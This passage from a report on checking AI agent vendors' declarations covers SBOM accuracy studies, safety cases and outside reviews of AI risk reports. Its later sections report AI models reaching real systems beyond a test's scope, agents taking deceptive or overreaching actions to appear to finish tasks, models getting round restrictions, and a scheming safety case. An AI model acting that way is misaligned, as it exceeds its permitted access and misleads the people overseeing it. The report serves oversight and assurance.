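Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, give an example from deepface, an open-source face-recognition project. One entry, cut to three lines, is:

```
"name": "facenet-pytorch"
"version": "2.5.3"
"license": "MIT"
```

Anyone with this entry can look up whether version 2.5.3 has a known security flaw, and a lawyer can check whether the MIT licence permits the intended use. The entry contains nothing about how well the package recognises faces.

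### How far the generators agree

Wang and colleagues produced 55,444 SBOMs by running six generators on 3,287 GitHub projects in C or C++, Java and Python, first with the October 2024 versions of the generators and then with the October 2025 versions. With the 2024 versions, the average agreement between pairs of generators on which packages a project contained was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java.

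Agreement varied widely around these averages. Two generators, Syft and cdxgen, agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects, while every pair that included ScanCode scored about 3% or less. When Wang and colleagues matched packages by name alone, without also requiring the same version or identifier, agreement between ort and Microsoft's generator on C and C++ projects rose from 2.7% to 76%, mainly because ort often left the identifier blank. Most other pairs changed much less, so strict matching does not fully explain the low averages.

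A year of development did not improve the averages, which in the second round were 6.77% for C and C++, 8.42% for Python and 8.70% for Java. The generators had also changed so much that, on average, each one's output matched that of its earlier version on only about half of the packages. A buyer who compares this year's SBOM with last year's could therefore mistake a change in the generator for a change in the product.

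All six generators filled in every field the formats require, which Wang and colleagues call an "illusion of completeness". CISA's plan to check attestation forms for completeness would have had the same weakness without the sampling.

To find out which lists were right, the researchers established the contents of 100 Python projects themselves, partly by hand. No generator found more than 58.5% of the packages, and none got more than 18.5% of the licences right. But the licence result covers only Python, and licence accuracy can be much higher in other languages. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 GitHub projects in ten languages and checked four generators against the actual components of 600 projects in three of those languages. The table gives its results for GitHub's and Microsoft's generators. The last two columns count only components that the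 generator correctly found.

| Language | Generator | Components found | Versions right | Licences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GitHub | 57.3% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Python | Microsoft | 66.4% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| Java | GitHub | 38.2% | 53.7% | 28.5% |
| Java | Microsoft | 98.4% | 95.6% | 8.7% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 86.7% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| JavaScript | Microsoft | 80.3% | 88.8% | 78.5% |

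The JavaScript figures probably make the generators look somewhat better than they are, because Bhuiyan and colleagues sampled only projects with a lockfile. Still, a buyer deciding whether to trust an SBOM needs to ask which generator produced it and what language the software is written in. Microsoft's generator found nearly every component of the Java projects but got more than nine in ten of their licences wrong.

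None of GitHub's 10,000 SBOMs met the US government's minimum requirements, because they all lacked the names of the components' suppliers. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) found that Syft, Trivy and cdxgen also omitted these names across more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's generator named a supplier for most packages, but in the hand-checked Python projects it was right less than 10% of the time, and a wrong name may leave a buyer worse off than a blank field.

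### What causes the errors

Many of the disagreements come from reasonable choices that nobody recorded. Prado and colleagues found that Syft listed all the packages in Rust projects but only 44% of those in JavaScript projects. For some JavaScript projects, it leaves out packages that developers use only to build and test the software. A buyer may not care about these packages because they are not part of the finished product, but attackers have used such packages to compromise software during development. Either including them or leaving them out can be right, provided the SBOM records which the generator did.

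Generators can also list the same package under different names. In one project, two generators listed a package under its alias, react-dom, while a third used its real name, @hot-loader/react-dom. A program comparing the lists would count the package as two different ones.

Other discrepancies are mistakes. Trivy left out a testing package, as intended, but kept another package that only the testing package needed, so that other package appeared to be part of the product. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a buyer could misread as meaning that the product had no outside components.

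Prado and colleagues conclude that most of the differences are systematic and that clearer standards would have to settle them. They suggest that each entry should record what a package is for and how the generator found it. Wang and colleagues also blame vague standards, but they found a second cause that is harder to fix. In the projects they checked by hand, developers had given no explicit version for 74.4% of the packages. A generator has no version number to copy for these packages, and if it guesses, the SBOM will look more precise than what the developers specified.

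According to Prado and colleagues, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for software products from December 2027, and a company's choice of SBOM generator could then put it in breach without anyone noticing.

### Whether SBOMs help the people who receive them

The usual argument for SBOMs is that they save time in an emergency. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in thousands of products. Companies with good component lists could search them for Log4j, while others had to inspect their systems or ask each vendor.

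Bhuiyan and colleagues tested part of this argument by looking up the component identifiers from each SBOM in OSV.dev, a public vulnerability database. GitHub's SBOMs led to the most matches in nearly every language. Trivy's generally led to the fewest, partly because many of its entries had no usable identifier. In C projects, only 17.7% of Trivy's entries had one.

Searching for vulnerabilities without a package's version can return irrelevant matches. A search for version 77.0.3 of the setuptools package returned two vulnerabilities, but a search without the version returned six. A buyer whose SBOM omitted the version would have had to investigate four flaws that did not affect the product. This is a serious limitation for GitHub's generator, which got only 21.6% of the versions right in Python projects.

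Researchers ran these searches, so the results are evidence of what recipients could do with an SBOM, not of how often they do it. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were adopting SBOMs or planning to. That figure doesn't measure how many recipients open the files, and a company can collect an SBOM from every vendor and never search one. Under OMB's current policy, SBOMs are supplied on request, so whoever receives one at least had a reason to ask. In an emergency, however, all the vendor's other customers will be asking on the same day.

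### From components to conduct

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get accurate declarations about agents. Generators built only to list a product's packages often disagree, even though a package is either present or not and researchers can install the software to check. An agent's conduct is much harder to determine, because nobody can install the invoice agent and list everything it will do.

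Suppose two laboratories test the agent on mismatched invoices. One reports 4 wrong payments in 2,000 and the other reports 30. Both counts may be correct, because the first laboratory used invoices with the wrong total and the second used invoices with one wrong item among fifty. This resembles the disagreement about testing packages, but a standard could settle which packages to include in an SBOM, while no standard can list every way an invoice might fail to match.

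More encouragingly, the SBOM errors suggest that records tend to be good where software needs them to work. Package managers use lockfiles to install the same versions each time, and cdxgen recovered about 99% of packages when it had a lockfile. The supplier's name, which programs don't need to run, is usually blank or wrong.

Software needs much of the information in an agent's declaration. The payment system has to store the $5,000 threshold in order to enforce it, and the scheduler has to store the starting time. Most of lines 2 to 6 of the sample declaration could therefore come from the kind of automatic export that Elsayed and Jones propose. But the failure rate in line 7, on mismatched invoices, is not stored anywhere until someone runs the tests.

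Standards could improve the lines on permissions more than the lines on test results. A standard could fix the names of actions and require vendors to list permissions that an agent holds but never uses. Vendors will be tempted to leave those out, as some SBOM generators leave out testing packages, but an agent that can edit bank details is dangerous even if it has never done so. A standard could also make vendors describe their test cases and the version tested in the same way. Buyers could then see why two failure rates differ, but they would still have to judge which set of invoices looks more like their own.

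### Bills of materials for AI

The two main SBOM formats can already describe AI systems. One of them, SPDX 3.0, includes fields for a model's type, training, limitations and performance. Its autonomyType field records whether the system can make a decision or take an action without human involvement, and the possible answers are yes, no and "no assertion".

For the invoice agent the correct answer is yes, which the buyer already knew when it bought an agent to work overnight. The field has no place to state which actions the agent takes, up to what amount, or after whose approval. A vendor can also choose "no assertion" and leave the question open. The field could still help a company with hundreds of AI products find the ones that need a closer look.

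A CycloneDX file can include a model card, a short description of a model with its intended uses, technical limitations and test results. Version 1.6 added claims, supporting evidence and signatures. A vendor could put the whole sample declaration into such a file, but the important parts would be ordinary sentences. A program could therefore confirm that a limitation was present, but not whether it was true or had become less strict since the declaration's last version.

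A bill of materials for an agent would be more useful if it treated each tool as a component and listed the limits on it. An entry for the invoice agent's payment tool might be:

```
"tool": "supplier-payments"
"permission": "pay approved suppliers"
"limit_without_approval_usd": 5000
```

If the accounts manager raised the threshold to $20,000 in December, an ordinary file comparison would reveal the change. The entry would not show how often the agent pays the wrong invoice below the threshold, so the vendor would still have to supply test results.

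OMB advises agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud platform to ask for one that describes the environment in operation. That advice fits AI agents even better, since customers can connect new tools after delivery. Every evening before the agent starts work, a vendor could export its tools and limits, compare them with the signed version, and keep the agent switched off if they differ.

The signature would still be useful because an automatic export covers only the systems connected to it. The export would miss an old administrator password that the agent can also use. A responsible person would have to look for such passwords and sign a statement that there are none.

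## Safety cases: declarations that must argue for themselves

A manager who signs a statement that no old administrator password exists may have searched every account or only asked a colleague, and the buyer cannot tell which from the signature. In a safety case, the vendor would have to describe the search and explain why it would have found such a password. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it too, and AI developers began using it in about 2024.

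### A safety case for the $5,000 line

A safety case starts from a claim about a system. The author supplies evidence for the claim and an argument for why that evidence is enough. The argument also rests on assumptions that the author does not prove.

The claim for line 4 of the invoice agent's declaration might be "In release 3.2, with the buyer's settings of 1 December 2026, the agent never pays an invoice above $5,000 unless a named employee has approved it." The vendor could argue for it in three steps.

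| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's payments go through one payment system | A list of every account and credential the agent can use, and three months of bank statements matched to the payment log | The list is complete |
| The payment system refuses any request above $5,000 without a valid approval | The rule in the system's settings, and 2,000 test requests, all refused | Nobody changes the rule after the tests |
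| Only a named employee can approve a payment | The login records and a second security check at each login | Employees do not share their logins |

If all three steps hold, the claim follows. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework that skips such steps and puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. For the invoice agent, 2,000 refused requests would prove little if the agent could also pay through a second bank connection. The first row addresses that possibility, and a reader who doubts that row knows to ask about the list of accounts.

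The vendor also assumes that each invoice is a whole bill. This assumption is missing from the table, and it is the one most likely to fail first. A supplier can split a $9,000 bill into two invoices of $4,500, and may do so honestly if it bills for each delivery. The buyer then pays $9,000 that nobody approved, yet every step in the table is still true, and so is the claim, because the agent has paid no invoice above $5,000 without approval. Under the declaration's nightly cap of $60,000, one supplier could collect the whole amount with 12 invoices of $5,000.

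More tests of the same kind would not reveal this. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) count evidence as support for a claim only if the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether a supplier can get round the limit by splitting a bill. The payment system would refuse all 2,000 large requests whether or not this was possible, so the tests are no evidence on the question. Barrett and colleagues gave their own verdicts in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because they thought the probabilities too subjective for numbers.

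Engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. The vendor could answer this one by claiming instead that "no supplier receives more than $5,000 in any seven days without approval" and having the payment system keep a running total for each supplier. The clerk would then have more payments to approve. A courier that charges $200 per delivery, for example, would need approval starting with its 26th delivery in seven days.

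The new claim also has a defeater, because a supplier that appears twice in the buyer's records would get two allowances. The vendor could add up payments by bank account instead. A dishonest supplier might open a second account, but the agent cannot change bank details, so an employee would have to add it. The vendor might reasonably stop there and write down that the limit depends on the employee who adds accounts.

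### The duty that followed Piper Alpha

A vendor that writes a safety case voluntarily can stop looking for defeaters whenever it likes. Britain took that choice away from offshore oil companies after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on the North Sea platform, killing 167 men. The night shift had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines after the first explosion, partly because their managers were reluctant to shut down without company approval.

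Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Until then, British offshore law had consisted largely of detailed requirements, and an operator that met them all could still miss a danger that no rule covered. Cullen recommended that operators find the major dangers on their own installations and argue that they had controlled them. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. An installation could not operate unless the regulator accepted its case. The operator had to resubmit the case after a major change.

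Buyers who send vendors a standard questionnaire are closer to the older system. If they ask whether large payments need approval, the vendor of the invoice agent will truthfully say yes, and nobody will mention split bills because the buyer didn't ask about them. The British duty would require the vendor to look for the problem, since it knows the payment software best. The buyer would still need someone who can recognise a poor answer.

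### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case, an independent adviser and official approval. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the subsequent review, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank and ignited on a hot pipe, and that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part.

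The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the Nimrod's safety case about 18 months before the crash, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

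The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He also found that BAE Systems had presented the job as complete while leaving about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

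A vendor whose agent has paid invoices for a year without complaints could easily make the same mistake. A year of genuine invoices is little evidence of how the agent would handle forged ones, but the vendor may conclude from the good record that it doesn't need to test them. An independent adviser's signature shouldn't reassure the buyer much either, unless the adviser can show which tests it repeated or which documents it checked.

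In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and a lack of input from the people who operated the equipment. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Writing them in-house would matter a great deal for agents. A consultancy can write a tidy safety case for the invoice agent, but the vendor's own engineers are more likely to remember the old administrator password.

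That December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review* that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority. But the ministry did not adopt risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Some AI researchers have since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the authorities that considered risk cases rejected them.

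Safety cases were still expensive after the reforms. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for the Nimrod's second safety case at more than £3 million. A furniture retailer can't ask for anything similar before it buys a refund agent, but it could ask for the table above, which would take an engineer who knows the payment system perhaps a day to write.

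### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. It would be hard to do, since a regulator could hardly exempt randomly chosen oil platforms from having to produce one.

The British offshore record is only weak evidence that safety cases prevent disasters. There has been no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 34 years since the regulations, but Piper Alpha was the only one in the 21 years between Britain's first North Sea gas production and 1988. If disasters had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in 34 years would be e^(−34/21), or about 20%. Britain also gave offshore safety to a different regulator and required better emergency equipment in the same period, so even a clear improvement could not be credited to safety cases alone.

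Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in her review *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or instructions for writing them, not data on whether they worked. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It lists seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. A survey and interviews can provide good reasons to expect a benefit, but they can't measure how many accidents a safety case prevents.

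Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have saved XV230. This is a judgment about one aircraft, made after investigators knew where the fire had started, but it is plausible because anyone could have inspected the hot pipe and the refuelling system before the fire. The evidence does not prove that safety cases reduce accidents, so the argument for asking vendors to write them has to rest on examples like this one and on the logic of the method.

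### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Leveson mainly objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The vendor of the invoice agent has an incentive to do the same, since its payment depends on the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

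Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired. They agree that much of the AI work falls short of this, because developers write the case after building the model and base it on tests just before release. They compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers make safe through design decisions, with testing as only one part of the case. Similarly, a vendor that starts its safety case while designing the payment system can easily add a running total, while one that starts the week before delivery may prefer to argue that split invoices are unlikely.

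An outside reviewer can also set out to prove the system unsafe. Barrett and colleagues did this with Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said a model would need a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can to cause such harm, and used test results to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

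Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. They first looked for examples of severe harm caused without stealth, and found them in software failures. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, software with privileged access had an ordinary error that the usual checks did not catch.

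The reviewers' point weakens one premise of DeepMind's safety case, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, even though the case was about scheming rather than accidents. Accidents matter more than scheming to most buyers of agents. An invoice agent with a valid credential could misread a bank code and pay 200 wrong accounts overnight.

The reviewers also couldn't establish which system the case covered. DeepMind limited it to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They found no definition of "severe harm" and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release, which may be too strict for an exploratory paper. They also praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, which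 made their review possible.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters of its own. Admitting doubts is the simplest remedy for one-sided arguments, but Barrett and colleagues also wanted an estimate of each remaining risk and a reason for accepting it. For the invoice agent, "a supplier may split a bill" would be a weak admission. The buyer would have a specific risk to accept or reject if the declaration said "a supplier may split a bill and collect up to $60,000 in one night, and the finance director has accepted this until March."

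Barrett and colleagues had no power to delay a release, whereas the British offshore regulator can keep a platform shut. That power is probably the strongest answer to the charge that authors argue for what they already believe, because an operator has to persuade someone who loses nothing by saying no. The drawback is that authors start writing for the regulator, and the document gets longer. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) reports that in June 2026, more than 16 years after the Nimrod review, Britain's nuclear regulator was still revising its guidance so that safety cases would support safe operation rather than mainly satisfy a process.

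### Vehicles with no driver

Driverless vehicle companies are closer to agent vendors than oil companies are, because they have had to argue for safety without being able to list every situation their vehicles might meet. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for such a vehicle should cover but does not set a maximum crash rate. Waymo published its method for building a safety case in 2023.

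The truck company Aurora completed a safety case before it began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, Paccar, which made the truck, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because some parts of the vehicle were prototypes. Aurora agreed but maintained that the truck did not need anyone there. The company that made an agent's underlying model can likewise ask for a person to be present if it is less confident than the integrator that wrote the safety case.

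Another company, Cruise, ran driverless taxis and had been telling the public that they were safer than human drivers. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested that claim. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but still struck her. The taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

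Pulling over is the standard minimal risk condition, and it is usually safer than stopping in traffic. Cruise's software relied on the assumption that nobody was under the car, and a driver who had just felt the impact would have been much less likely to assume that. The next month, the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

One crash does not show that Cruise's taxis were more dangerous than human drivers overall. But average crash rates could never have revealed this fault, because it mattered only in a rare sequence of events. Cruise also gave the press an early account that described the braking but left out the dragging. Such an account can badly mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate.

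The invoice agent's safe state has a similar weakness. Leaving a doubtful invoice in a queue is harmless with most suppliers, but if the invoice is a final demand from the electricity company, the office may lose power. The vendor could list the suppliers that the buyer must pay on time and alert an employee when one of their invoices enters the queue.

### Risk reports from AI developers

Anthropic now publishes long risk reports that have much of the structure of a safety case. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic also lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, which may catch errors but is not an independent check.

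*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. One disclosure concerned a failed assumption. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The filters could have passed every test during that time, because the exchanges took a route that bypassed them. The first row of the invoice agent's table guards against the same failure.

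Outside review of these reports began in 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR also reviewed later reports, and what it could find depended heavily on what Anthropic let it see.

METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but other facts, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. A buyer should also judge a vendor's argument separately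 from its conclusion, since a safe agent can come with a bad safety case and the next version may not be safe.

METR had less information for its October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning but are unlikely to discover that a figure is wrong.

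The November review was different. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

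The public sentence thus understated the acceleration without being strictly false, since 1.97 is below two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after reading METR's wider findings on the company, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that the threshold "has already been crossed".

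METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic gave it the private one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes 11 weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Besides reading documents, they interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

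The access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. METR did have scores for those models, which were essential because a company can use a model in its own research for months before the public hears of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. Most of the METR team estimated that the current pace of improvement was about twice the earlier one, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers of the published findings cannot recalculate that range because they do not have all the evidence METR had.

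*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors read AI companies' internal analyses and safety cases as well as their test results. The November review illustrates why. A company buying an agent could require the same access in its contract, so that a reviewer bound by confidentiality can compare the safety case the vendor gives customers with the one its engineers use.

The review would have to be quick. METR published its findings 113 days after the date of the models they covered. In that time, Anthropic working at twice its earlier pace would have made as much progress as it used to make in about seven and a half months. An invoice agent changes less, but a vendor that replaces its model every two months would do so at least once during a review that long.

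## How a declaration can be checked

A buyer can check much of the invoice agent's declaration in an afternoon, far less than the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. Lines 3 to 6, on access, approval and spending caps, depend on settings that an employee can inspect. Line 7, on mismatched invoices, describes how the model behaves, so the buyer needs to test the agent before it starts work and check its logs afterwards. Outside assessors can go further and examine the vendor's own records, if the vendor lets them.

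### Inspecting permissions and settings

To check that the agent cannot change bank details, the buyer would list every account the agent can use and look up each account's permissions on the settings pages of the payment and supplier systems. An employee should then log in as the agent and try to change a dummy supplier's bank details, because a settings page could be out of date or apply to a different account.

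A setting can differ from what people believe it to be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

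Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration alone. The first of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't begin investigating until July. Anyone working in the test environment could have found the error by trying to open an outside web page.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and report if it succeeds. A buyer could do the same with a copy of the invoice agent and a bank account that holds no real money. If the buyer tells the agent to try any route it can find to pay $5,001 without approval, the agent may find the old administrator password sooner than an employee would.

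An inspection can establish that the agent can pay only approved suppliers, but not that it will pay the right one. It also covers only the moment when it takes place. Mavračić deals with part of this second limitation by giving every exception to a rule a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. If the accounts manager had entered December's $20,000 threshold as such an exception, it would have expired automatically in January.

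### How many clean tests are enough

If nothing outside the model enforces the $5,000 limit, line 4 depends on the agent waiting for approval as instructed. Suppose the buyer tests it with *n* invoices above the limit, and the agent never pays one without approval. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper bound), provided the tests are independent, as in the example of 1,000 tests on bank details.

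For a large company that receives 10,000 invoices above $5,000 a month, the bound works out as follows.

| Tests without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Unapproved payments a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but 3,000 clean tests can't rule out ten unapproved payments a month. Each of those payments is above $5,000, so ten would cost the company more than $50,000 if all were wrong. Ruling out more than one a month takes 30,000 clean tests, and a vendor that replaces its model every two months would have to repeat them for each new model, for a total of 180,000 tests a year.

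The tests also have to differ from one another. If the vendor makes 30,000 test invoices from 30 templates, changing only the date and the amount, the agent may handle all 1,000 copies of a template the same way. The 30,000 tests would then provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and the upper bound would be near 10%.

Any failures raise the bound. The vendor reported 4 wrong payments in 2,000 tests for line 7, a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.46%. With 20 mismatched invoices a night, the agent might pay one wrongly every 11 nights instead of every 25. A buyer deciding whether to pay a clerk to check for mismatches should probably use the higher rate.

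Disproving a claim takes far fewer tests than confirming it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general release models were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customers. The true rate in that test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but a single violation is enough to disprove the claim that the model stays within scope. At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one.

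### Moving the limit out of the model

If the payment system refuses every transfer above $5,000 that lacks an approval, the buyer doesn't need to estimate how often the model disobeys in order to trust the limit. An agent that attempts such a transfer 0.1% of the time would make ten attempts a month, and the system would refuse all ten. The buyer instead has to check whether the rule is switched on, whether it covers every way the agent can move money, and who can change it.

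Dozens of tests may be enough to check a rule enforced by ordinary software, which usually treats the same request the same way each time. The buyer can therefore concentrate on edge cases. It could request exactly $5,000, then a cent more, then the equivalent in euros, then a payment that reuses an old approval. It could also send two requests at the same moment, and repeat that test because the outcome can depend on timing.

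If the payment log also records refused attempts, the buyer can measure how often the agent disobeys during real work, without any money leaving the account. A sudden rise from ten attempts a month to a hundred would be a good reason to suspect that the model has changed.

The Manufacturer Usage Description standard (RFC 8520), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2019, lets network equipment enforce a manufacturer's declaration about its device. For example, the manufacturer of a smart light bulb knows which few machines the bulb needs to contact and lists them in a file on its website. When the bulb joins a network, it gives the network the file's address. A program fetches the file, checks the manufacturer's signature and turns the list into rules for the router or switch. If malware later directs the bulb to attack a bank's website, the network can block the traffic.

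The bulb's owner does not need to trust the manufacturer to keep a promise, because the bulb can't contact anything outside the list. However, the manufacturer can make the list longer than necessary. The rules also limit which machines a device contacts, but not what it sends them. A security camera allowed to contact its maker's server could upload video that the owner never agreed to share.

For the invoice agent, a file of this kind could list the invoice mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system. The network would block access to everything else, and the payment system would apply the limits on amounts. Neither could detect an invoice forged in an approved supplier's name, so the buyer would still have to act on the warning in line 11.

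RFC 8520 was meant for devices with a specific purpose. It would suit a general office assistant much less well, because an assistant that browses the web would need a file that allowed most of the web. The standard also works only if manufacturers write the files and networks read them. The same problem applies to agents, but a large buyer could overcome it by requiring the file as a condition of purchase.

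### Why clean tests may not carry over

Payment rules cannot determine whether an invoice matches its purchase order when the wording is ambiguous, so the buyer still has to test how the model handles these cases. The results can mislead if the test invoices are easier than real ones. METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. A vendor that tests only easy invoices will therefore see little of this behavior.

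The way testers set up a task can also greatly change the measured rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of part of a system card, reports a total failure rate of 0.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in one test. In another, testers wrote the beginning of the work and let the model continue, and the model's rate of destructive behaviour was 18% to 25%. Both figures can be correct, but a buyer whose agent often takes over half-finished work from other agents would learn more from the second.

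The same summary reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At a rate of 0.01%, an agent that needs ten completions per invoice and handles 200 invoices a night would get round restrictions about once every five nights. A vendor should therefore give failure rates per finished task. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often lack consensus on how to measure how often agents fail, so a buyer can't assume that two vendors count failures in the same way.

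#### Inputs from someone who wants the agent to fail

A fraudster can keep trying until something works. If the agent pays only 1 forged invoice in 1,000, a fraudster who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of being paid at least once. After a success, the fraudster can send more invoices like the one that worked.

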